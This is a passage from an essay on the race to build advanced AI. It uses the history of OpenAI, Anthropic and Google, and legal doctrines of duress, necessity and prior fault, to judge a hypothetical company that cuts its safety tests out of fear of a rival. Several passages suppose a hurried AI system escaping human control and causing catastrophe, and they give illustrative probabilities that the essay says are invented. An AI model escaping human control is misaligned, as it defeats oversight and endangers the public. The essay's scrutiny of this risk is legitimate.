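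There is little sign that DeepMind became less careful in response. Altman heard in December 2015 that it would make "massive counteroffers" to OpenAI's recruits, and OpenAI raised its founding team's salaries by $100,000 each, but competing for staff need not shorten anyone's safety tests. OpenAI may also have helped Google by publishing its research, which can speed up a rival without frightening it. Sutskever reported in 2017 that DeepMind had used one of OpenAI's published algorithms. The following January, Andrej Karpathy, a researcher who had moved from OpenAI to Musk's car company, Tesla, warned Musk that if OpenAI had too little money to compete, it might be "making things worse" by publishing its work, since Google could copy any advance and use it on a far larger scale.

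### The departures that produced Anthropic

Some of OpenAI's staff then came to fear OpenAI. Seven former employees, led by the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei, founded Anthropic in 2021. In *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026), former employees say the group left mainly because it thought OpenAI's leaders did not take safety seriously enough and could not be trusted with such powerful technology. Some also mentioned personal conflicts between Altman and Dario Amodei. Transformer describes the founders as alarmed by OpenAI's pace of progress. Their belief was closer to "a rival is racing" than anything Altman had written about Google, and they had better evidence for it because they had worked at OpenAI.

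Even so, a person who thinks a company is moving too fast doesn't have to start another one. Anthropic explained its choice in *Core Views on AI Safety* (March 2023), arguing that some safety problems may appear only in the most capable systems, so researchers who stay far behind the frontier might miss them. It acknowledged that safety-motivated research could speed up the deployment of dangerous technology. It also said it had trained the first version of its model, Claude, in spring 2022 and had chosen to use it for safety research before offering it to the public.

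This restraint does not seem to have reassured OpenAI. In November 2022, rumours spread inside OpenAI that Anthropic was developing a chatbot, according to a report by Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel in The Atlantic a year later. OpenAI's leaders told employees to launch one within weeks, and ChatGPT appeared on 30 November. If this account is right, it closely resembles the story of A and B. OpenAI heard that a competitor had a product, but either didn't know that the competitor was holding it back or didn't expect it to do so for long. OpenAI had other reasons to release a chatbot, such as learning how people would use it, so the rumours may have affected the timing of the launch more than the decision to launch.

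### Google's response to ChatGPT

Google had invented the transformer, the design behind ChatGPT, and had a chatbot, LaMDA, that only a limited number of people could try. ChatGPT's popularity changed Google's approach. In December 2022 The New York Times reported that Google's management had declared a "code red". A month later the newspaper described an internal presentation in which Google planned to "recalibrate" how much risk it would accept when releasing AI, and to speed up its reviews. Google announced a public chatbot, Bard, in February 2023. Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, OpenAI's largest backer, said of Google that he wanted people to know "we made them dance". In April Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory.

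Google's response is the clearest case of one company's release making another hurry. Google already had the technology and had been cautious with it, but it changed course within weeks. It also became willing to accept more risk, which matters because a company can release a product sooner without becoming less careful. But Google mainly feared losing search users and the advertising income they bring, which has little to do with superintelligence and is a poor excuse for endangering the public.

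OpenAI's founding doesn't quite fit Merton's pattern of a false belief that comes true, because Altman had not told Musk in 2015 that Google was racing. The founders feared that Google would win, so they built a competitor, which eventually gave Google a reason to race. Altman's other belief, that somebody would build AI whatever anyone did, has since become common. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* (September 2026), Connor Martin, a former US Treasury official, described a "collective fatalism" in the industry. People who start AI companies because they believe AI will be built anyway help to fulfil their own prediction.

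### Profit, talent and technical progress

All these companies might have hurried even if none had feared the others, and the simplest alternative explanation is money. It fits OpenAI's beginnings poorly. The founders chose a nonprofit, and when Musk and Altman privately drafted the opening of its announcement, both wrote that the pay was low compared with what others would offer. Money mattered more later. In the 2017 negotiations, Brockman and Sutskever admitted that they had let the prospect of a financial return in two or three years "drive our decisions". When Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, it raised more than $81 billion at an initial valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #86*.

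Investors can also punish restraint. Martin points out that AI stocks fell in September after the heads of the main American companies called for a slowdown. He says the companies see their situation as a kind of prisoner's dilemma, in which neither OpenAI nor Anthropic will slow down without assurance that the other won't take advantage. This is an assurance game rather than a prisoner's dilemma, unless the profits from winning are so large that each company would race even with that assurance.

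Competition for talent also explains some of the hurry. In early 2016 Musk wanted OpenAI to achieve something significant within six to nine months so that leading researchers would take notice, and Brockman noted that Facebook was paying one engineer $800,000 a year. A company competing for these researchers has to look as if it is winning, whatever its leaders think about AGI. The limited supply of talent also limits how much a new company adds to the race. Sutskever came from Google and would presumably have kept advancing AI there, so some of what OpenAI achieved would have happened elsewhere.

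Technical progress is another possible cause of the race. Sutskever argued in 2017 that neural networks, the brain-inspired programs behind modern AI, had been the right idea for decades and had only lacked fast enough computers. He expected the hardware to become ten times faster each year for the next four or five years, and thought researchers would find the right algorithms once they could run large enough experiments. If he was broadly right, several companies would have tried to build AGI by the 2020s even if Altman had never written to Musk.

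Fear therefore probably sped up a race that technology and money would eventually have started anyway. Profit seems to have driven the later events more than it drove the founding of OpenAI. The best evidence that fear made a difference is the timing of ChatGPT's launch, which came within weeks, and of Google's reaction to it. A difference of a year or two matters a great deal if Amodei is right that this much extra work on today's models could greatly reduce the danger.

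### Whether a careful company improves the field

In its defence, Anthropic says it changes how the other companies behave. A spokesperson told Nolan that the company has tried to create "a race to the top on safety" by showing that a careful developer can succeed commercially and by getting companies to compete on safety. This is plausible, because customers and researchers may prefer the more careful company, and its competitors may then copy it. A careful company might also take the place of a careless one.

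The main reply is that every new company is one more that could cause a disaster. If three companies each have an independent 10 percent chance of causing one, the chance of at least one disaster is about 27 percent. Adding a fourth company that is twice as careful, with a 5 percent chance, raises the total to about 31 percent. To offset the risk it adds, the newcomer would have to persuade each of the others to reduce its risk from 10 percent to about 8.4 percent. If it instead frightens them into hurrying, and their risks rise to 12 percent each, the total is about 35 percent. But if it drives one of the original three out of business and leaves the other two unchanged, the total drops to about 23 percent.

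A careful company can make the race safer or more dangerous, depending on whether its influence on the other companies outweighs the pressure it puts on them. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East reported that Anthropic did best in the July 2026 edition of a regular safety ranking, with a C+ and a score of 2.66, while xAI, DeepSeek and the French company Mistral failed, with scores between 0.33 and 0.65. No company got an A in any category. The ranking supports the claim that Anthropic is more careful than its competitors, though Mistral complained to Axios that it penalises companies that release their models openly.

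It is harder to show that Anthropic has made the other companies more careful. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment because of its broader tests and its work with outside testers. This fits a race to the top, but OpenAI may have had other reasons. The companies have also lowered their standards together. The index also describes how Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta gradually reversed their bans on military uses between 2024 and 2026, and Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) covered a wider retreat. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* describes a vicious cycle in which loosening safety commitments speeds up development, which gives companies more reason to loosen them again.

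OpenAI's history should also worry anyone who relies on a company's good intentions. It too began as the careful alternative. Altman wanted safety to be a "first-class requirement" and promised to support regulation aggressively. As late as 2018, Brockman wrote, "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies", and said that OpenAI was not willing to destroy the world in a close race. By 2021, some of his former colleagues had founded Anthropic because they no longer trusted OpenAI to be careful. In September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic over safety concerns.

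### The November 2026 statement

The best-known recent version of this criticism is *The MisAnthropic Statement*, organised by the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit. It appeared on 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. The statement says Anthropic warns that self-improving AI could escape human control "yet races to build it first". It also accuses the company of using its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff while weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for self-serving regulation. More than 1,000 people signed within a week, including Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and has long warned about superintelligence, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible.

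The Center's director, Dan Hendrycks, said the signatories all saw the danger of a company that "convinces itself its own dominance is the greater good", as Constantin (2026) reported in *‘Not a safe AI company’*. This is an objection to the careful-company argument itself, because almost any founder can believe they would be a safer winner than the current leader, as Altman and Musk did when Google was ahead.

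One of the Center's more specific charges is that Anthropic presents self-improving AI to investors as a core advantage while warning the public about it. The excuse of competitive pressure is consistent with a company building a technology it warns about, but a company that advertises the technology as a reason to buy its shares sounds less reluctant.

Critics also fault Anthropic for dropping, in February 2026, its commitments to pause unilaterally. This does not prove bad faith, because a company in an assurance game can sincerely want mutual restraint and still refuse to stop alone. But a promise to stop alone is the kind of costly signal that Kydd thought could reassure a frightened rival, and Anthropic's competitors now have less reason to expect it to hold back.

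The Center also says that Anthropic lobbied to weaken AI safety bills. Anthropic had faced a related dispute in October, when its draft of a federal bill leaked. Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's dealings with the federal government, said the draft put its published proposals into legislative language for a few congressional offices and left out some things the company would like to see in law. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, objected that circulating a bill is understood as asking for what is in it, and found the terms unacceptable.

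Anthropic has defended itself publicly in general terms. Ten days after the statement appeared, the spokesperson who told Nolan about the race to the top also said that the company remained true to its vision of putting "safety and humans at the center". That addresses the charge that Anthropic has abandoned its principles, but not the charge that it speeds up its competitors, which Amodei had already conceded when he wrote that being ahead accelerates the field.

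The statement's introduction says that Anthropic's rivals are racing too, but that Anthropic is different because it presents itself as a safety company. That is a fair reason to accuse Anthropic of hypocrisy, but companies that never promised to be careful owe just as much to the people they endanger. OpenAI reportedly rushed to launch ChatGPT because of a rumour. Google accepted more risk to protect its search business. In 2023 Musk both signed an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems and founded xAI. Igor Babuschkin, another xAI founder, signed the statement against Anthropic, although xAI did far worse than Anthropic in the safety ranking.

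Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Nolan that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic the company most likely "to get everyone killed". That could be true even if Anthropic is the most careful company, because the one furthest ahead would be the first to build something it can't control.

### Companies and countries

The American companies have a way out that the United States and China lack. They share a government, which could require all of them to run the same tests or stop at the same point, so none would have to trust the others. Such rules would not bind DeepSeek or Mistral, and companies make them harder to pass by lobbying against them, sometimes by invoking China. A company that helped defeat a law that would have restrained its rivals as well cannot easily say that it had no choice.

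A company can also choose not to enter the race. The United States cannot choose whether it has a powerful rival, but Altman and Musk could have decided not to found OpenAI, and the Amodeis could have left it without founding a competitor. Criminal law is often less forgiving of people who say a dangerous group pressured them if they joined it voluntarily. Google's position is somewhat different because it was already developing AI when the others arrived, but it still chose how to respond to ChatGPT.

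Staying out would not have stopped Google, and the founders would have given up their chance to influence a technology they feared. But if Google had built a dangerous AI, the founders would have been in no more danger than anyone else.

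## Real, imagined or self-created duress

A has one defence for everything it did that year, which is that B was racing. But A made several decisions, and the facts changed between them. Suppose that A and B each planned eighteen months of tests, starting in April, and that events went like this:

| | What happens | Is B racing? | Why A thinks B is racing |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | A cuts its tests to six months | No | B's chip order |
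| July | B hears about A and cuts its own tests to six months | Yes | B's chip order |
| August | A's safety staff ask for the other twelve months back, and the managers refuse | Yes | B's chip order |
| October | A learns of B's shorter tests and releases its own system | Yes | B's shorter tests |

In April, A was under putative duress. Like the taxi driver who mistook a late customer for a robber, it responded to a threat that did not exist. By October, the threat was real, so the duress was genuine. The duress was also self-created, because B sped up only after A had frightened it.

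August is harder to classify. B was racing by then and A's managers believed it, so the duress was real, but they believed it because of the chip order. If somebody had explained that order, they would have stopped believing in a race that was really under way. In *Regina v Abdul-Hussain* (1998), the English Court of Appeal held that a danger must "operate on the mind" of the person pleading duress when they commit the offence. B's shorter tests could not do that in August, because A had not heard about them. A's excuse was therefore no better than in April, although the threat now existed.

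Cutting safety tests is not usually a crime, so A would probably never have to plead duress. Duress cases are still useful, because judges have had to decide, often on awkward facts, when pressure excuses people who endanger others.

The legal theorist Larry Alexander argues in *Causing the Conditions of One's Defense* (2011) that we should assess a person's guilt separately at each time they act. In one of his examples, a driver with epilepsy sets out knowing that he has not taken his medication. He is to blame for starting to drive, but he is not responsible for what the car does during a seizure. If Alexander is right, even a complete excuse for what A did in October would not change whether A was to blame for its decision in April.

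Even if A made only one decision, in April, it may also need a defence for sticking to it. In *United States v. Bailey* (1980), four men who had escaped from jail said that threats and conditions there had forced them out. The U.S. Supreme Court held that an escaped prisoner who pleads duress or necessity must justify staying away as well as leaving, and must show a genuine effort to return once the pressure has lost its force. A could have restored its tests in any month, so it needs a reason for each month in which it did not. Treating the whole period as one long act would not help A, since that act would have begun when there was no threat.

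A may still have had an excuse in April. Francis Conway, the driver in the Court of Appeal's *R v Conway* (1988), said that two young men had run towards his parked car and his passenger had screamed at him to drive off. A few weeks earlier, the passenger had been in a car with another man when a gunman shot that man, and had narrowly escaped. Conway took the two men for assassins and sped away, but they were plain-clothes police officers. The court quashed his conviction for reckless driving because the judge should have let the jury consider a form of duress. The Law Gazette's *R v Safi and others* reports that in 2003, in a case about the hijacking of an Afghan airliner, the court said a defendant can plead duress without showing that the threat was real. There is a dispute about whether an honest belief is enough. English law requires a reasonable belief for duress, according to the Crown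 Prosecution Service's *Defences* (2018), but not for self-defence, as Jahangir, Child and Crombag explain in *Prior fault and contrived criminal defences*.

### Why a later race does not excuse an earlier decision

In October A may be tempted to say, "We cut our tests because B is racing, and now everyone can see that it is." The argument against this has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Duress excuses a decision only if a threat, real or imagined, led the person to make it.
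2. A threat can lead someone to make a decision only if the threat, or their belief in it, already exists.
3. In April B was not racing, and A only believed that it was.
4. So B's later racing cannot excuse what A did in April. Only A's belief at the time could do that.

The first premise explains why someone can't discover an excuse afterwards. Suppose the taxi driver runs a red light because she is bored, and later learns that her silent passenger had a gun in his coat and was about to order her to do it. She was in danger, but the danger had nothing to do with her decision. The second premise holds because causes do not come after their effects. The third is part of the story, and other versions change it.

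A's belief in April would have been the same if B had never reacted. Another company, C, might make the same mistake about its own competitor in the same month, on the same evidence, and cut its tests by the same amount, without its competitor reacting. If later racing could excuse an earlier decision, A would have a better excuse than C simply because A's mistake did more damage.

A could reply that it merely foresaw the danger. People don't always have to wait for a danger to arrive before acting. In Abdul-Hussain's case, six men hijacked an airliner flying from Sudan to Jordan because they feared that the Sudanese authorities would return them to Iraq, where they expected torture and probably execution. The trial judge refused to let the jury consider duress. He counted five steps from detection in Sudan to execution in Iraq, and thought the defence required a virtually spontaneous reaction.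 A defence lawyer answered that, on this reasoning, nobody could plead duress until the firing squad was raising its rifles.

The Court of Appeal quashed the six convictions. It said that if Anne Frank had stolen a car to escape from Amsterdam, English law would not have denied her a defence on the ground that she should have waited for the Gestapo to knock on the door. Judges have since become stricter about timing. The Crown Prosecution Service cites a 2005 judgment in which Lord Bingham said that if a person does not expect the harm to follow almost immediately, there may be little doubt that they could have avoided committing the crime. But the Anne Frank example is still morally convincing, and it seems to help A.

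Anne Frank, however, was already in danger. The Gestapo was looking for Jews in hiding and would have kept looking if she had stayed where she was. B was not about to race in April, and would have kept testing for eighteen months if A had done the same. A threat leaves someone no reasonable way out only if they would still face it after refusing to do wrong, and A would not have faced B's racing if it had kept testing. If A did foresee that B would race, it foresaw a reaction to its own haste, which is a very odd excuse for that haste. A company that really foresaw this would be in a worse position than one that blundered, because it would have known that it could prevent the race by not speeding up.

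A more modest version of the reply is that B might have raced one day and A wanted to be safe. An earlier judgment, which the Court of Appeal relied on in the hijacking case, warned that a person cannot justify a crime "merely to secure his own peace of mind". That seems right here too, because a rival might always race one day. If that possibility were enough, every developer would always have an excuse for haste.

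There is also a philosophical objection to judging decisions by the facts at the time. Bernard Williams imagined a version of the painter Paul Gauguin who abandons his family to live on a South Sea island, hoping to become a great artist. Nobody could know in advance whether he would succeed, and Williams thought only success could justify his choice. A could likewise say that it gambled on its reading of B and that the gamble succeeded.

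The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* replies that people may cite a good result when they justify a past choice, but that whether the choice was justified depends on the information they had when they made it. Williams was also writing about whether Gauguin's choice was rational, and he allowed that it might still be morally wrong. Even if Williams is right about Gauguin, his argument gives A little support. Gauguin wanted to paint great pictures, and he did. A says that it wanted both companies to go slowly and was afraid that B would race, so B's racing is not a success for A.

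### The other histories

The third premise is false in some versions of the story. Biggs's test, which asks what B would have done if A had believed it was going slowly, gives four histories, and the classification differs between them:

| | A cuts its tests in April | A releases its system in October |
|---|---|---|
| A's belief caused the race | Putative | Genuine and self-created |
| B would have raced anyway | Genuine | Genuine, not self-created |
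| A's belief sped the race up | Putative | Genuine and self-created, until B would have raced anyway |
| B never races | Putative | Putative |

If B had secretly decided in January to cut its tests, A faced a real threat in April that it had not created. But A did not know about the decision. It was still relying on the chip order, so its belief was no better justified than in the original story. The U.S. Supreme Court dealt with similar luck in *United States v. Di Re* (1948). Police arrested Michael Di Re because he was sitting in the car of a man suspected of selling counterfeit petrol coupons, and they found a hundred counterfeit coupons on him when they searched him at the station. The court held that the search was unlawful because a search is "good or bad when it starts" and what it turns up cannot make it legal.

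The comparison is limited, because the rule about searches is meant to protect people from the police. But it shows why someone can be right without having had a good reason. The police at least found coupons that were already there, while in the original story there was nothing for A to find in April.

The threat was real, so if racing was the only way to prevent a grave harm, A may have done what the situation required without knowing it. That could matter in judging whether A's act turned out for the best, but it matters much less in judging whether A was to blame, because A would have raced even if B had been harmless.

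When A's belief only speeds up the race, the classification of A's duress can change over time even if A does nothing new. Suppose that in July, because of A, B cuts its planned tests from eighteen months to six. B's investors would have made it cut them to twelve the following January, whatever A did. If A releases its system in October, it has created all the pressure it is under, because B would otherwise still be planning eighteen months of tests. If A waits until February, it has created only half the pressure, because B would have cut six of those twelve months anyway.

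This history also gives A its best version of the foresight argument, because a race really was coming in April and A's restraint would not have prevented it. But A did not know about B's investors. If it had, it could have compared itself with Anne Frank, though it would still have had to explain why it needed to act nine months early.

If B never races, A's duress is putative, however sure A becomes of the threat. If A's haste makes B more secretive, and A takes that secrecy as proof that B is racing, A has created evidence of a threat that does not exist. Its duress is still putative, but A has less excuse for being misled by evidence it produced.

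If the public evidence is a fair guide, American developers who say the Chinese government is racing to superintelligence seem, for now, to have a claim to putative duress at most. Some of the pressure between companies is easier to confirm. Google faced a real competitor once ChatGPT succeeded, and it had not provoked OpenAI by rushing out its own chatbot, so in that respect its position was better than A's.

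### Right about the race, wrong about the reason

In October, A is right that B is racing but may be wrong about why. A's managers may think B wants to dominate everyone else when B is racing because it is afraid of A. In that case, the duress from B's racing is real, but the wish to dominate that A's managers see in B is imagined.

A person who provokes an attack can still be in real danger from it. In Alexander's example, Bertha writes to Ben that she will kill him the first time she sees him. When they meet, Ben draws a gun to protect himself, as Bertha had hoped, and she shoots him first. Ben was as dangerous to her as a murderer would have been. But Alexander and his co-author Kimberly Ferzan concluded that because Ben was an innocent aggressor, Bertha could at most have an excuse for shooting him, not a justification.

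Bertha set out to deceive Ben, whereas A frightened B by accident. But Ben is innocent whether or not Bertha meant to deceive him, and B is likewise innocent of the ambition that A suspects. (B may still be to blame for endangering the public by shortening its own tests.) So A should not describe its haste as resistance to an aggressor, even if B's haste is as dangerous as an aggressor's would be.

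In a race to advanced AI, the purpose often does affect the danger, because much of what people fear is what the winner would do next. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that B's hurried system would escape human control and cause a catastrophe. If it did not, B would have a decisive lead. Suppose a company bent on domination would abuse that lead 80 percent of the time, and a frightened one 5 percent of the time. The chance of disaster if B wins is then

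0.10 + 0.90 × 0.80 = 82 percent if B wants to dominate

0.10 + 0.90 × 0.05 = 14.5 percent if B is only afraid

These numbers are invented, but they show how a mistake about B's purpose can make the threat look more than five times as grave as it is. The mistake matters even more to A's excuse, because A can't count the whole 14.5 percent as risk it would prevent by winning. If A tested its own system just as briefly, that system may have the same 10 percent chance of escaping, so winning would prevent only the abuse. A thought it was preventing a 72 percent chance of abuse, but the real chance was 4.5 percent, and A imposed a 10 percent chance of catastrophe on everyone to prevent it. That choice might be defensible if B wanted to dominate, but it is very hard to defend if B was only frightened.

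B's purpose matters less if fear alone would make the winner dangerous. A country that thinks its rival wants to conquer it might use a decisive lead to disarm the rival while it can. If a frightened B would abuse its lead 60 percent of the time, the chance of disaster is 64 percent, not so far from 82 percent. A rival can also change its mind or its leaders after winning. And a frightened authoritarian government might still use a victory to make its rule permanent, so Americans who learned that China was racing out of fear would still have some reason to worry about a Chinese victory. At the other extreme, if A stands to lose only customers, it will lose them whatever B's motives are, but that is not a very grave threat.

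### A rival who makes no demand

So far A has been pleading duress. But unlike the robber in the taxi, B is not using a threat to make A do something, and it would probably be relieved if A stopped racing.

In the Supreme Court of Canada's *R. v. Ryan* (2013), this distinction decided whether a woman could plead duress. Nicole Ryan's violent husband had threatened to kill her and their daughter. She agreed to pay a hit man $25,000 to kill him, but the hit man was an undercover police officer. The trial judge accepted that she had acted out of intense and reasonable fear, and acquitted her on the ground of duress. The Supreme Court ruled that duress did not apply, because her husband had not threatened her to make her commit a crime. (It halted the case anyway, since a second trial would have been unfair to her.)

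The court contrasted duress with self-defence, in which an attacker's motive is irrelevant. Self-defence doesn't fit A's case well either, because it concerns force against the attacker, and most of the people A endangers have nothing to do with B. In duress and necessity, the people harmed are usually innocent third parties.

Even a demand is not enough for duress if it is for something other than the crime. The Crown Prosecution Service describes a man who robbed several building societies because a loan shark had threatened him and his girlfriend with serious violence unless he repaid a debt. He could not plead duress, since the loan shark had demanded the money but had not told him to commit a crime. An investor who tells A to make a profit is in some ways like the loan shark, but does not threaten violence. B has not asked for anything. According to the encyclopedia entry *Excuse*, a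 threat must also be illegal to count as duress. B is free to build AI as long as it obeys the law.

A could plead necessity instead, but some American courts have limited that defence. Casebriefs' *United States v Contento Pachon* reports a ruling that necessity requires pressure from physical forces of nature, not from human beings. Because B is human and makes no demand, a court that applied the rules for necessity and duress strictly would allow A neither defence.

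That seems arbitrary, since a person in danger has the same reason to escape whether or not anyone has told them what to do. The judges in *United States v. Bailey* noted that modern cases tend to blur the distinction between duress and necessity. English courts have gone further and recognised a defence of "duress of circumstances". The Court of Appeal gave it that name when it decided Conway's appeal, taking the idea from the case of a driver named Willer. A gang of twenty or thirty youths had surrounded Willer's car in a narrow road, and one shouted that he would kill him. Willer escaped by driving slowly along the pavement and through a gap into a shopping precinct. The youths had threatened him, but nobody had ordered him to drive on the pavement. The court also quoted Lord Hailsham's view that ordinary duress is just the "species of the genus of necessity" that wrongful threats produce.

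Duress of circumstances is therefore the closest legal match for competitive pressure. The defence does not require B to have meant to force A into anything. A's mistake about B's purpose does not rule it out, although the mistake still affects the assessment of how serious the danger was and whether A's response was reasonable.

The defence of duress also requires a threat of death or serious injury, so fear of losing customers or investors would not count. According to the Crown Prosecution Service, the people under threat must include the defendant, their immediate family or someone for whose safety they could reasonably feel responsible. A government can claim this responsibility for its citizens, but it is less obvious that an AI company can claim it for the free world.

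The response must also be proportionate, and the defence is still an excuse. It depends on whether a sober person of reasonable firmness might have done the same, not on whether the act was right. Outsiders would therefore remain free to stop A, as they are in cases of ordinary duress.

A could try to justify its haste, rather than merely excuse it, by pleading necessity, meaning that it chose the lesser evil. English courts often treat necessity and duress as one defence, but Jahangir and colleagues describe necessity separately, with an example based on a real case. Doctors separate conjoined twins, knowing that the operation will kill one of them but that both will die without it. The doctors can defend the operation by comparing these outcomes, and A would similarly need to show that its haste endangers people less than a victory for B would. On the invented figures for a frightened B,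 a hurried victory for A is only slightly less dangerous than a hurried victory for B, 10 percent against 14.5, and that assumes A would never abuse its own lead. In April the comparison gives A no defence, because neither company would have been hurrying without A's haste.

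## Whether one's own fault defeats the excuse

By October B really is racing. Suppose this pressure would excuse a company that had done nothing to cause it. A did help cause it, because B sped up only after A had frightened it. If A was to blame for frightening B, it has what lawyers call prior fault, meaning blameworthy earlier conduct that created the conditions now offered as an excuse.

According to *Exculpation as Inculpation* (Christopher 2017), the criminal law mostly responds to prior fault by taking the defence away. Most theorists would instead let A keep its defence for what it does in October and blame it for what it did in April. A may be to blame either way, but the choice affects how much blame it deserves and whether others should help it or stop it in October. Legislators and judges made these rules for gangs, forest fires and knife fights. None of the cases discussed here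 concerned AI, so the rules can serve only as moral analogies.

### Withholding the defence

Some American states have withheld a defence even from people who were not at fault. Robinson (1985), in *Causing the Conditions of One's Own Defense*, imagines a man whose camper van has a defective muffler. A spark from it starts a forest fire, and he burns a strip of land as a firebreak. At the time, Colorado allowed people to plead that they had chosen the lesser evil only if the emergency arose through no conduct of their own, so the man would have had no defence to arson, even if he could not have known about the muffler. Some self-defence statutes similarly excluded anyone who "provoked" an attack. Read literally, they denied the defence to a man whose neighbour attacked him for painting his own house an annoying colour. Robinson objects that someone who causes an emergency blamelessly is no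 more to blame than someone who had no part in it.

The Model Penal Code, which the American Law Institute published in 1962 as a pattern for state legislatures, makes the defence depend on fault as well as causation. A reckless person knows about a serious risk and ignores it, while a negligent person should have known about it but didn't. Under section 2.09(2), people who recklessly put themselves where they are likely to come under duress lose the defence completely. If they were merely negligent, they lose it only for offences that require no more than negligence. Under section 3.02(2), on choosing the lesser evil, a person who recklessly caused the emergency loses the defence only for offences that require no more than recklessness, and a person who negligently caused it loses the defence only for those that require no more than negligence.

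Section 3.02(2) does not mention people who cause an emergency on purpose. Taken literally, it would let an arsonist keep a defence that a careless camper would lose. DeGirolami (2009), in *Culpability in Creating the Choice of Evils*, reads the section more sensibly, so that someone who causes the emergency on purpose has no defence to an intentional offence.

The House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, adopted a harsher rule for duress in *R v Hasan* (2005). Hasan said that a violent drug dealer had threatened him and his family to make him commit a burglary. As Jahangir and colleagues explain, English courts had previously asked what the defendant himself foresaw. A man who joined a gang kept the defence if he had not expected the gang to force him into anything worse than minor offences. Lord Bingham asked instead whether the defendant should reasonably have known that his associates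 might coerce him in any way. He wanted to discourage people from associating with known criminals.

Baroness Hale preferred a narrower rule. She thought that a woman who knows her violent husband will force her to do the housework should still have the defence if he forces her to shoplift. The same distinction applies to companies. Every company expects its competitors to push it into cutting prices or working longer hours, but that is different from expecting them to push it into endangering the public.

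Although A did not join a gang and B is not a criminal, A's conduct was in one respect worse than joining a gang, because gangsters are already dangerous and B was harmless until A frightened it. Lord Bingham's question would be whether a reasonable company would have foreseen that cutting its tests might put it under pressure from B. Scholars have described this kind of reaction since 1950, so A would find it hard to argue that the pressure was unforeseeable.

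### Whether a wrongdoer deserves the defence

DeGirolami gives the fullest argument for withholding the defence, using an example based on a case he argued as a prosecutor. Joe and Jane come home after a night of heavy drinking. On Jane's account, Joe stabs her in the head with a broken bottle. He can't find a telephone and gets no help from a neighbour, so he drives her to hospital while drunk. When the state charges him with drunk driving, he pleads necessity.

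Driving Jane to hospital was probably the best thing Joe could have done by then. But DeGirolami thinks that to call an act justified is to express approval of it, and that a person has to deserve this approval. Suppose Joe's friend Fred, who is just as drunk, arrives after the stabbing and drives Jane to hospital instead. Fred has a better claim to the defence than Joe would have had for doing the same thing, because Joe is still the person who stabbed her.

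Joe could still win. DeGirolami would have courts presume that a defendant has no necessity defence if their purposeful, knowing or reckless crime directly caused the emergency. The defendant could overcome the presumption with some evidence that they did not commit such a crime or that it did not directly cause the emergency, or with evidence that the evil they avoided clearly and substantially outweighed the one they chose. The prosecution would then have to prove that the defendant was not justified. Since Jane might have died, DeGirolami thinks a jury could well acquit Joe.

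A would have more trouble passing that last test. Under the invented figures for a frightened B, a hurried victory for A was only slightly less dangerous than one for B. That is hardly a clear and substantial improvement when A's own haste helped create the choice.

DeGirolami's rule is also stricter than it first appears. Joe is at fault because he stabbed Jane, whether or not he thought about how she would get to hospital. By the same reasoning, if A recklessly endangered the public when it cut its tests in April, the rule would apply even if A never thought about B, as long as B's reaction was not too remote or accidental a consequence.

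DeGirolami applies the same reasoning to duress. A man might join a terrorist group, change his mind, and then blow up a building only because the group threatens to kill him. The threat may overpower him just as it would anyone else, but DeGirolami thinks the man does not deserve the excuse.

### Blaming the earlier act

Robinson prefers to judge the two acts separately. In his main example, a man who wants to destroy his enemy's farm starts a forest fire that threatens a town, so that he will have to burn the farm as a firebreak. If the law took away his defence for burning the farm, he might have less reason to save the town, and the farmer could lawfully stop him from burning it. It would also be odd if two people set fire to the same field side by side and only one of them acted rightly.

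So Robinson lets the man keep his defence for burning the farm, but convicts him of intentionally destroying it because he started the forest fire with that aim. If the man had only been aware of a risk that his fire would lead somebody to burn the farm, he would be guilty of recklessly destroying it. If he should have been aware of the risk but wasn't, he would be guilty of negligence. If he was not negligent about the farm, he would be liable only for any offence he committed in starting the forest fire.

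Robinson treats excuses the same way. A threat that would overwhelm an ordinary person is just as hard to resist when the person threatened helped bring it about. He also thinks the Code is wrong to assume that anyone who risks coming under pressure also risks doing whatever they later do under it. Someone might walk into danger to help a kidnapped relative, with no idea that the kidnappers will force them to commit a robbery.

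Robinson's approach can also take in conduct before April. He imagines a police officer with poor eyesight who leaves his glasses at home, mistakes what a suspect is holding for a gun and shoots him dead. The officer may honestly have believed that he was in danger, but Robinson asks whether the officer knew, when he left his glasses behind, that he might make such a mistake. Similarly, A's managers may have sincerely misread the chip order in April, but they may have known for years that they had nobody who could tell a competitor's commercial purchases from preparations for a race.

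The firebreak saves the town, so people should want the man to light it even though he started the forest fire. A's release in October, by contrast, does nothing to stop B's system from escaping control, and it adds a second system that might escape. Robinson's approach would let A keep whatever defence it has in October, but that defence may be weak.

### Frank, Bertha and the frightened rival

Alexander's *Causing the Conditions of One's Defense* agrees with Robinson that a person should be blamed for the earlier act, and tests the idea on a case of duress. Frank wants to kill Frida. The Mob wants her dead too, but she knows its members and would never let them into her house, whereas she trusts Frank. He goes to the Mob's headquarters hoping they will threaten to kill him unless he kills her. They do, and he kills her. Frank has the excuse of duress if we look only at the killing, but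 he is still guilty of murder because he went to the Mob as part of a plan to kill her.

Bertha, who tricked Ben into drawing a gun so that she could shoot him, is also highly culpable for sending the threatening letter. Alexander adds that she is to blame for not telling Ben afterwards that the letter was a hoax.

Neither case is quite like that of a company that provokes a frightened rival. Bertha's case is closer in how the danger arises. Ben, like B, was peaceful, and he drew his gun only because Bertha had made him afraid. The Mob was already dangerous when Frank went looking for it. Frank's case is closer in who gets hurt. Frida had threatened nobody, and neither have most of the people A's system might harm, whereas Bertha shoots the man she frightened. A better comparison would have Bertha firing at Ben across a crowded street, where she might hit bystanders.

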